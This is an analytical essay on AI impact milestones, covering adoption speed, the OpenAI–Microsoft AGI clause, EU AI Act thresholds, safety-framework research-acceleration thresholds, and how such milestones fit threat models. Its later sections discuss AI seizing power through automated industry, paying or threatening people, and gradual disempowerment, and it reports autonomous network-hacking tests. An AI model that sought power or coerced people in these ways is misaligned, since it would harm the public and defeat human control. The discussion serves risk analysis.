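By a rough comparison, AI has spread through work about six times as fast as electric motors spread through factories, and much depends on whether that early pace continues. Motors supplied 11% of factory power in 1904, about 21 years after their first use in a factory. Anthropic's scenarios assume that in mid-2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, people used AI for 10% of the instances of tasks it could affect. This measure is not quite equivalent to a share of factory power, but it is closer than the share of firms using AI.

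Factories took another 15 years to go from 11% to just over half. AI would reach half in early 2029 if it remained six times as fast, or in 2041 if it slowed to the speed of electrification. Its early lead supports expectations of rapid change, but much of that lead comes from people trying a tool that needed no new equipment. The next stage depends more on reorganisation, and the 2026 surveys show little sign that this has raised output yet. David himself warned against using the history of motors to predict the path of a later technology.

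In the growth example's most favourable scenario, the model could meet the test of 20% annual growth only if firms adopted it fully within about 16 years. Electric motors took 46 years, from 1883 to 1929, to provide nearly 80% of factory power. AI would therefore have to spread about three times as fast as electricity over the whole course of adoption, so it could lose up to half of its early lead over electricity and still meet the test.

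## A contract, a law and safety frameworks that use impact thresholds

When a contract or law uses an AI milestone as a trigger, a company may lose its rights to a technology or take on new legal duties once the milestone is reached. If the milestone is defined by impact, those consequences can depend on prices, customers and computing power as well as on the AI system. OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest outside investor, had an agreement of this kind for nearly seven years.

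### OpenAI's profit test

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, which describes a copy released during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The definition mattered a lot because OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to the technology if its board determined that the company had built AGI. Readers of the charter disagree about whether the definition describes an ability or a state of the economy.

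In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, Microsoft and OpenAI added a test called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which relies on reporting by The Information. Microsoft's share of those profits was $92 billion at the time. The total for the earliest investors was about $100 billion, according to a passage from The Information quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Microsoft planning documents from early 2023 also give $92 billion as a target return on investments of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

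Some accounts of the test leave out the word "ability". The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes systems that need to generate the money, but the passage Willison quotes requires only "the ability to generate" it. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so it could not have met a test based on actual profits before then. It could have met one based on ability even in a year of heavy losses, if Microsoft approved the method of calculation, as the contract entitled it to do.

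The test makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until the technology could earn enough to pay them what OpenAI had promised. It also gives the parties a number to calculate, which they can argue about more productively than "most economically valuable work". It is an odd description of intelligence, because a company might earn $100 billion from a narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements, while a system that outperformed every scientist would earn nothing if its developer gave it away.

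### The same model with different profits

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells an AI assistant to 50 million office workers for $100 a month each. Running the assistant costs $40 a month per customer, and the company spends $16 billion a year on research, staff and other fixed costs. Its annual profit is

(price − running cost) × 12 × customers − fixed costs,

which comes to $20 billion, so it would earn $100 billion in five years. Each of the other rows in the table changes one condition and keeps the same model.

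| What changes | Annual profit | Time to earn $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 billion | 5 years |
| A rival forces the price down to $70 | $2 billion | 50 years |
| A ban closes markets with a fifth of the customers | $12.8 billion | About 8 years |
| Scarce chips raise the running cost to $55 | $11 billion | About 9 years |
| The main rival fails, and the price rises to $130 | $38 billion | Under 3 years |

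Competition has the largest effect here because a price cut directly reduces profit. A price war could make AI more useful to the world while moving the company further from the milestone. Customers would pay $30 a month less for the same work, and none of that benefit would appear in the company's accounts.

Testing for the ability to earn profits, instead of actual profits, removes only some of this dependence. Like Cotra's deployment assumption, it lets the board ignore the years customers take to sign up. The board would still have to assume a price, a number of buyers and a set of countries where sales were legal. One method might use today's price of $100, and another the $70 the company could charge after its rivals responded. Microsoft's right to approve the method therefore gave it some influence over these assumptions.

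The reported wording also gives no time period. A company that makes $2 billion a year would earn $100 billion in 50 years. Unless the method set a deadline, almost any lasting, profitable business would eventually qualify.

Another difficulty is that the parties to a contract can influence whether its conditions are met. OpenAI bought much of its computing power from Microsoft, and in October 2025 it committed to buying another $250 billion worth. Microsoft's prices therefore affected OpenAI's profits. OpenAI could also have changed its profits by spending more or less on research.

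The companies' leaders also disagreed about what AGI meant. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that AGI was within sight, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and proposed world economic growth of 10% a year as the real test. Each position suited the company that held it. Microsoft would lose its rights once AGI was reached, and a growth test would probably be met late, because it depends on robots, law and adoption across the whole world. Nadella may still have been sincere, since many economists with nothing at stake also prefer to judge AI by growth.

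### From an expert panel to fixed dates

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also reduced how much depended on one. Under the terms announced by OpenAI (2025):

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, would last until AGI.
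- OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The Decoder had put that share at 20%.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived.

A panel makes it harder for one side to declare AGI when doing so suits it. But the announcement didn't include the standard the experts would apply. If the experts had to judge a system's ability to earn profits, they would still have to make assumptions about prices, competitors and markets. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

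The October agreement also set thresholds for computing power, which would apply to the models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before any declaration. The parties could check these limits by adding up the computation used, without a sales forecast or a panel's opinion.

The companies dropped the trigger in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The new terms use calendar dates, so neither company has to prove anything about an AI system or the economy to know when its rights end.

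At the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When one asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and could have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, but Brockman's remarks had no such effect. Siegler (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term.

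### Reach in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Article 51, as consolidated in July 2026 and published in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, gives two routes into the systemic-risk category:

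1. The model has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.
2. The European Commission decides that the model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of models on the first route.

For the second route, the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Five concern the model and its development: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used for training, the kinds of input and output, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The other two concern reach: the number of registered end-users, and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The law presumes such an impact once the provider has made the model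 available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

Spread evenly over the EU's 27 countries, that would be only about 370 businesses in each. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the computing threshold, and it scores respectably on evaluations but well behind the best models. In January the company has 3,000 registered business customers in the EU. During the year a competitor raises its prices, and by December the company has 12,000. The model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have not changed, but the presumption about its reach now applies and the Commission has a reason to consider designating it.

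The presumption covers only one of the seven criteria, so the Commission would still have to weigh the others and issue a decision. If the company later fell back to 8,000 business customers, it could ask for a reassessment, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* provides for when a provider gives reasons.

A provider in this position would also have a serious legal argument against designation. Article 3(65), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a strict reading, a mediocre model can't pose a systemic risk however many firms use it. Recital 111 supports a broader reading because it treats high-impact capabilities and a significant impact through reach as alternatives, and Article 51 also refers to "capabilities or an impact". The broader reading seems more natural for designation,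 since the reach criteria would otherwise add little. But the European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Registered users are also an imperfect measure of reach, because the count can depend on how a provider distributes its model. If 50,000 firms use a bookkeeping program with the model built in, Annex XIII doesn't make clear whether the model has 50,000 business users or one. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download might have hardly any registered users even if its model were widely used.

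The first route also depends on the outside world, though less obviously. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a model can lose that status as rival models improve. A provider whose model passes the computing threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission must also update the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, so the same amount of training computation can have a different legal effect later.

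However, a model that qualifies by the first route isn't exempt just because few people use it. In the notation used earlier, the OpenAI profit test was a version of I(m, w), so a bad market could keep even a highly capable model below the threshold. The Act's test is closer to "C(m) or I(m, w)", so wide adoption can bring a weaker model into the category, but it isn't required for a highly capable one.

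Providers of models classified as having systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply even to models published under an open-source licence. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

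### Why a regulator might count users

The case for including reach is that many harms increase with use. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations and people have two billion conversations with it a year, it gives such advice about 2,000 times a year. A second model that is ten times as likely to give such advice, but has only five million conversations a year, gives it about 50 times. A regulator that tested only the models would worry more about the second, although the first causes 40 times as many incidents.

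Wide use also means that a single flaw or outage in a model can affect many firms at once. Ten thousand firms that all depend on one model could make the same accounting mistake on the same day, which would be unlikely if each used a different system. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers this kind of harm because it refers to effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model and their customers.

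Counting users is a poor way to detect a harm that one user can cause, such as making a biological weapon. Sarma and colleagues' preference for capability triggers fits these cases. The two routes in Article 51 handle both kinds of harm reasonably well, as long as the computing threshold and the Commission's evaluations cover the models that are dangerous even with few users.

The routes also differ in timing. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold, which can happen before training has finished. Reach can be measured only after release. This delay matters less for harms that grow with use, because they start small. But a popular chatbot can gain 10,000 business customers faster than a regulator can complete an assessment, so a designation based on reach will tend to come after the model is in wide use.

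### Speeding up AI research

AI developers set thresholds for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards. Several frameworks have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress would leave less time to discover and fix dangers. Developers revise these frameworks often, but the 2025 versions show the main ways of writing such a threshold.

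OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two alternative conditions for its highest level of AI self-improvement. A model reached that level if it was able to act as a superhuman research scientist, or if AI sped up development enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also separated impact from ability. Its acceleration threshold required that people had used AI to make progress substantially faster than in the past. Its automation threshold required that AI could do all the work of any Google team engaged in improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. In Anthropic's policy in 2025, the lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher threshold was the ability to cause a dramatic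 acceleration in AI progress. This combines ability and impact, because what a model can accelerate depends on the laboratory using it.

Much of that dependence comes from computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and even a brilliant idea has to wait for its experiment to finish. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, and suppose AI makes everything else a times as fast. The project then takes f + (1 − f)/a of its original time, so

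speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/a).

As a grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. This applies the growth model's reasoning about weak links to one laboratory.

Suppose two laboratories have the same AI model, which makes all work other than waiting 20 times as fast, and a project used to take each of them 100 days. In the first laboratory, 10 of those days were spent waiting. The other 90 days of work shrink to 4.5, so the project now takes 14.5 days. That is a speed-up of 6.9, which meets a fivefold threshold. In the second laboratory, 40 days were spent waiting. The other 60 shrink to 3, so the project takes 43 days, a speed-up of only 2.3. Even if the model did all the remaining work instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 2.5. A laboratory cannot reach a fivefold speed-up if waiting took up 20% or more of its original project time.

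The second laboratory could cross the threshold by buying chips. If it had four times as many and could divide its experiments among them, the waiting would fall to 10 days and the whole project to 13, a speed-up of 7.7. Part of that speed-up would come from the extra chips, which alone would have cut the project from 100 days to 70. A threshold that compares progress with a past year therefore needs a rule for separating the effect of AI from the effect of a larger budget. If the laboratory had to wait for a power connection before using the new chips, the date of the milestone would also depend on the local grid.

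The strongest objection to this calculation is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. In the second laboratory, an AI system that chose experiments well enough to need only a third as many would cut the waiting to about 13 days, for a speed-up of about six. Coey raised a similar possibility about the growth model. Skilled researchers can also learn a good deal from small experiments, or spot a bug before it wastes a week of computing. So f depends partly on the AI system, and treating it as fixed understates what a very capable system could do.

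There must be some limit to how far research skill can replace computing power, because an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and somebody eventually has to run the large experiment. The limit probably varies with the kind of research. Improving the software that runs a trained model may need only short tests, while finding a better way to train the largest models may need weeks of computing for each attempt. Two forecasters could agree about a model's scores on research tasks but disagree about whether it would speed up research fivefold, because they had different projects in mind.

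Basing safeguards on a measured speed-up is risky because models can move between laboratories. If the second laboratory measured a speed-up of 2.3 and applied only light safeguards, a thief with more chips could use the same model to pass the fivefold threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addressed this by also letting a model reach the highest level through ability alone, so a model that was a superhuman research scientist would have qualified even if a shortage of chips limited the speed-up.

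## Impact milestones as prerequisites in AI threat models

A threat model that begins "once AI is transformative" makes an impact milestone a prerequisite for the harm it describes. Whether that makes sense depends on how the harm would happen. AI could break into banks' computers without first raising economic growth, but it would have to be in use throughout the economy to gradually take over people's role in it.

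### What four routes to catastrophe need

In an AI cyberattack, the system finds weaknesses in the computers that banks, hospitals or power grids rely on, and either a person or the system itself exploits those weaknesses to do damage. The attack needs no robots because the targets are already online. It also needs little power. On the earlier estimates, a thousand frontier agents would draw at most about 2 megawatts, compared with 6,000 megawatts for the impact milestone in the example of the two grids. Licensing requirements wouldn't delay an attacker who is already breaking the law.

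In threat models involving an engineered pathogen, AI gives someone scientific help they would otherwise lack. They still have to make the pathogen in a laboratory, so the threat depends on who can do that work and how strictly governments control laboratories and materials. It depends little on how widely ordinary businesses have adopted AI.

AI that runs industry might use the factories, vehicles and power grids it controls to seize power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith points out that AI could take over automated infrastructure much more easily than infrastructure that needs human workers. Without robots, an AI system might pay, persuade or threaten people into doing its physical work. But Carlsmith stresses that an AI system that seeks power won't necessarily get it, especially on a large scale.

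Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the slowest route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labour and thinking. As AI replaces both, people could permanently lose their influence, even if AI improves only in small steps and no system tries to take over.

| Route | Robots | Energy | Permissive law | Wide adoption |
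|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No, because the targets are computers | Little, because a few copies may be enough | No, because attackers ignore the law | Little, because victims need only depend on computers, not on AI |
| Engineered pathogen | Not necessarily, because a trained person could do the laboratory work | Little | Weak controls on laboratories and materials would help; rules about AI in the workplace hardly matter | Little |
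| Seizure of power by AI that runs industry | Yes, or many people willing to do the physical work | A lot, for the AI and for the factories | Yes, at least until the AI has control of industry | Yes in industry, energy and transport, but not in every school or shop |
| Gradual loss of human influence | For physical jobs, but not for office work, culture or government decisions | A lot, because copies must run across the whole economy | Yes, or law that changes too slowly | Yes, because adoption is how the harm happens |

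An impact milestone therefore suits the gradual route but is a poor prerequisite for a cyberattack. It is reasonable for the industrial route if it uses a suitable measure. The share of factories and power stations under AI control would be a better measure than economic growth, because official GDP might lag behind an industrial explosion.

### A dangerous model in a slow world

An impact milestone is a good prerequisite for a threat only if models usually meet the milestone in worlds where they could carry out the threat, and usually don't meet it in worlds where they couldn't. If a model could carry out the threat without having met the milestone, anyone waiting for the milestone will miss the danger.

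A dangerous capability is most likely to arrive before an impact milestone when outside conditions limit AI's effect on the economy but not an attacker's use of it. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, reported by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), AI that replaced all cognitive labour would raise GDP by only 19%. Even if the whole gain came over only ten years, it would add less than two percentage points a year to growth, far short of the 20% in Cotra's test. Yet the same AI could do the work of a skilled hacker or virologist.

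Jones argues that the weak links that slow the benefits of AI may speed up its risks, because breaking one essential link can do a great deal of damage. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle and one leaked, a failure that better engines would not have prevented. For AI, Jones gives the example of a criminal or terrorist using a system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

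The growth model used earlier gives a rough idea of this asymmetry. If σ is 0.5 and the economy gets k times as much of a group of tasks that accounts for a share s of spending, then

Y_new / Y_old = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

Making software unlimited, with s at 2%, would raise output by about 2%, as before. Cutting it to a tenth of its present level would lower output by 15%, and cutting it to a hundredth, by 66%. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, even the cut to a tenth would halve output. These figures describe a lasting loss and ignore backups and paper procedures, so a short outage would reduce output far less. Still, an attacker might need to break only one link in the economy to cause a large loss, whereas AI would have to strengthen almost every link to raise growth to 20%.

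In late 2026, some AI systems have impressive hacking skills, but the economy has hardly changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to break into a simulated company network without human help. The two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design had gone through a security review and that the testers had not deliberately left a way in. But in a survey early in 2026, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firms' productivity.

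The test has important limits. The institute switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions of the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Breaking into one simulated company also falls far short of causing a catastrophe. But the result is evidence about a dangerous skill that a forecaster looking only at productivity statistics would have missed.

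The cyber threat also depends on the outside world, but not on the conditions that matter most for growth. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging a dangerous capability by whether it changes existing risks, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders. The same model is less dangerous to a bank that repairs its software within hours than to one that takes months. So a threat model for cyberattacks needs a claim about defences, and the phrase "once AI is transformative" doesn't include one.

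### A harmless model in a fast world

The opposite mistake is a false alarm, where I is 1 and H is 0. Suppose the AI in the growth example's most favourable world is a collection of thousands of specialised systems. One translates contracts, another schedules deliveries and a third controls a welding arm. None of them can form a plan outside its own job, and they can't do so together either. With good robots, ample power, permissive law and quick adoption, they could still raise growth to 35% a year. The prerequisite "AI is transformative" would hold, but the collection could not plot to seize power.

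Carlsmith puts a 20% chance on there being no strong incentive to build AI systems that make plans and understand how power works, even if such systems are affordable. He reasons that many valuable tasks, such as translation and classifying proteins, don't seem to require either ability, and that factories may prefer specialised systems.

Davidson was explicit about this gap in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He lists milestones that his economic framework can and can't predict:

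| Can predict | Can't predict |
|---|---|
| AI can readily add $10 trillion a year to GDP | AI understands its own situation, for example that it is an AI |
| AI can readily automate 30% of research and development | AI is better than people at persuasion or deception |
| GDP is growing at 30% a year | AI would kill everyone if its goals conflicted with ours |
| AI's cognitive output exceeds that of 10 billion people | |

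Most threat models in which AI seizes power depend on something in the right-hand column. Davidson thinks the two columns are probably correlated, and that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to. That seems reasonable, since that work includes military strategy and political campaigning. The correlation is less reliable for earlier milestones, such as adding $10 trillion a year, which AI might do mainly through routine office work.

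If a government prepared for an AI takeover whenever growth rose, false alarms might lead it to restrict useful systems, and people might stop listening to later warnings. But growth that is a false alarm for takeover can still be a warning of other threats. The same thousands of specialised systems could put most people out of work, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require any of them to make plans.

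### Counting deployment twice

An impact milestone can also distort the arithmetic of a threat model. Suppose a forecaster, with invented numbers, gives

- a 60% chance that AI will have the necessary capability;
- a 50% chance that people will deploy it widely, if it has the capability;
- a 10% chance of catastrophe, if both of these happen.

The risk from this route is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3%.

Now suppose the forecaster starts from an impact milestone that requires both capability and wide deployment. Its probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and multiplying by the 10% chance of catastrophe again gives 3%. A cautious reader might remember that regulation and slow adoption could get in the way and multiply by another 50% for deployment. That would lower the answer to 1.5% by counting the same obstacles twice. The correct factor for deployment at that stage is 100%, because the milestone can't arrive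 without it.

This mistake is easy to make when two people supply the numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten estimates for transformative AGI by 2043, which include a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation, multiply to about 0.4%. Anyone who used the 0.4% in a threat model and then lowered it for regulation would be counting regulation twice. Misreading a capability forecast as an impact forecast causes the opposite error. Someone who took the 60% above for the chance of the full milestone would leave out deployment and get 6%.

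A subtler version of the problem can arise when "deployment" means different things in the milestone and the threat. If the milestone requires wide commercial use but the threat requires armies to put AI in charge of weapons, a separate factor for military deployment is legitimate. That factor should probably be higher than it would have been without the milestone, though, because a society that has handed most of its economy to AI is more likely to do the same with its armed forces.

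Even the correct 3% leaves out any harm that doesn't need wide deployment. Let h₁ be the chance of catastrophe with wide deployment and h₀ the chance without it. Then

risk = Pr(capability) × [Pr(deployment) × h₁ + (1 − Pr(deployment)) × h₀],

where both deployment terms assume that AI has the capability. If h₀ is 4%, perhaps because of cyberattacks, the total risk is 0.6 × (0.05 + 0.02) = 4.2%. A threat model that begins with the impact milestone can't include the extra 1.2 points.

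### How Carlsmith separates capability from deployment

Carlsmith's argument is a good example of how to avoid double counting. It concerns AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and it has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capabilities that makes plans and understands how gaining power would help it | 65% |
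| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 40% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

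Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and he had always treated the numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

Carlsmith's first premise covers capability. The next three cover deployment: the incentives to use such systems, whether dangerous ones will look attractive, and what happens once some are in use. Regulation and caution matter only in these later premises, where they lower the chance that people will deploy a dangerous system or let the damage grow.

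He also explains in a footnote why he didn't start with transformative AI. AI that disempowered everyone would certainly be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, but that transformation is what he is trying to forecast, so "it's the result, not the cause". He adds that disempowerment doesn't require any particular rate of economic growth.

The first premise still depends on the outside world in two ways. Whether the systems are affordable depends on the price of chips and electricity. And Carlsmith defines advanced capabilities as outperforming the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. The report dates from April 2021, so "today's world" means the world of that year. He acknowledges that the tasks that bring power can change dramatically as society and technology do. If banks and governments had nearly unbreakable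 software by 2040, an AI that hacked better than any human might meet the 2021 definition but have little power.

This does limited damage to his argument, because the first premise uses the definition only to decide which systems to consider. The later premises address whether those systems could gain power, and there he considers the conditions at the time the systems exist. For example, he says a system's hacking ability should be judged against the defences of its own day.

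Carlsmith invites readers to put their own forecasts into the first premise and even to use a different milestone there. A reader who changes the milestone also has to revise the other numbers, because they were estimated for a world in which the AI in the original premise was merely possible. If a reader replaced that premise with "AI raises growth to 20% a year", gave it a 30% chance and left everything else alone, the product would fall to about 2.4%. But an economy growing at 20% because of AI has already overcome many of the obstacles to deployment, so some of the other numbers should rise. Others might fall, since specialised systems that make no plans could be causing the growth.

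### Repairing the premise

A vague prerequisite can change what people decide. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 wargames in which participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The phrase "once AI is transformative" can be made more precise in several ways, which suit different threats.

A threat modeller could specify a reference world, such as "AI that would raise growth to 20% a year if robots, power supplies, laws and habits of adoption stayed as they were in December 2026". Fixing the world makes the premise a claim about the AI model alone. But any catastrophe would happen in the real world, not the reference world. An AI system that could do little physical harm in 2026 might do much more in a later world with 50 million robots in factories and homes. Nobody could test the premise directly, either, because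 the real world would keep changing.

Still, stating an assumption explicitly makes it easier to criticise and lets readers judge the criticism for themselves. Ishizaki and Sugiyama say that their model of an AI that repeatedly improves itself "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) considers this assumption highly unrealistic.

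Another option is to assume deployment. According to Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI risk scenarios, Epoch AI has defined transformative AI as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". Like Cotra's definition, this removes only the effect of slow adoption. It works tolerably well for planning against the worst case, but it is a bad choice for gradual disempowerment because it assumes that societies will let AI into every institution, which is one of the main points in dispute.

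Splitting the premise into capability and deployment is usually better because it prevents double counting and lets a forecaster use different evidence for each part. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar division into three stages: a capability exists, people use it widely, and society changes. The capability premise should also name the ability that the threat requires. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks some such abilities separately, including cyber skills at four levels of difficulty and simplified versions of the tasks an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers. Scores on these tasks are much better evidence about a cyber threat than a growth forecast is.

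The drawback of splitting is a longer chain of estimates. Carlsmith warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the final answer. People may also fail to imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. He checked his own estimate with a shorter argument of three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check because he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six.

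The most informative fix is to estimate the risk separately for fast and slow worlds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capable model exists and that there is a 30% chance of a fast world, with good robots, ample power, permissive laws and quick adoption, and a 70% chance of a slow one.

| Threat | Risk in the slow world | Risk in the fast world | Overall risk | Overall risk if the chance of a fast world is halved |
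|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 1% | 20% | 6.7% | 3.9% |

The two threats have similar overall figures but require different policies. Slowing adoption would greatly reduce the gradual threat but do nothing about cyberattacks, which need better defences or tighter control of the model. Sarma and colleagues say more generally that decision-makers get little from a bare 20% forecast and need to know how their own choices would change it.

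Estimating risks for each world takes more work, and real worlds don't divide neatly into fast and slow. The model can also change the world it starts in, perhaps by supplying its own robots. A reasonable compromise is to split the premise for every threat but add separate worlds only for threats that depend heavily on robots, energy, law or adoption.

### When harm does run through adoption

For some threats, an impact milestone is a better prerequisite than any test of a model. Convergence Analysis points out that modest systems can also transform society. A collection of them might show no dangerous skills in any test and still do the damage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Adoption would then be the cause of the harm, so a threat model would need to include it.

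Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that could drive AI adoption. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. Investors may prefer AI because companies can copy it for the cost of computing, while people take years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that mostly don't apply to AI. As people's wages shrink, they have less power as customers, and a state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

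*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain, in which capable AI leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of paid work, and people without work can't afford what they need to survive. Much of the prevention would therefore have to happen after the AI exists, by managing how society uses it and making sure people can still meet their needs.

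Even for this route, economic growth may be the wrong impact to measure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the economy could appear to thrive while people's influence over it shrank. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and a steep fall in that share would be a more direct warning than a rise in growth.

In the growth example without robots, the tasks that AI makes free and unlimited end up with almost no share of spending, so nearly all income goes to the people and machines doing physical work. Electricians and nurses might then have more economic power than before, even after AI had taken over all office work. They could still lose political and cultural influence if AI wrote the laws and most of what they read. A shortage of robots might therefore prevent the economic part of gradual disempowerment but not the political and cultural parts.

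Jedlička doubts that adoption would go as smoothly as this threat model requires. In the gradual scenarios, every feedback makes matters worse, and societies drift towards catastrophe without serious opposition. History suggests that people organise against technologies that threaten them, that governments respond differently, and that adoption can stall or reverse. New York's taxi drivers are a small example. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, and that institutions which resisted would lose out to those that didn't. Neither side can yet settle this with evidence from AI itself. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that adoption will take decades, there will be more time for resistance to form, but also for people to get used to depending on AI.

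The pace of adoption matters much less if AI systems act on their own goals. Convergence Analysis argues that "adoption" is the wrong concept for powerful AI agents, because how fast they change society would depend on their goals and capabilities. An agent that can hack, earn money and copy itself might spread without anyone choosing to adopt it. This is another reason to keep separate prerequisites for gradual disempowerment and a deliberate seizure of power.

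An impact milestone also has to come early enough to be useful. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills once they believe AI will soon replace those skills, which could weaken people's position before AI can do the work. If a threat model uses AI taking over most jobs as its milestone, much of that loss might already have happened by the time the milestone is reached. Smaller changes, such as fewer young people training for an occupation, would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms.
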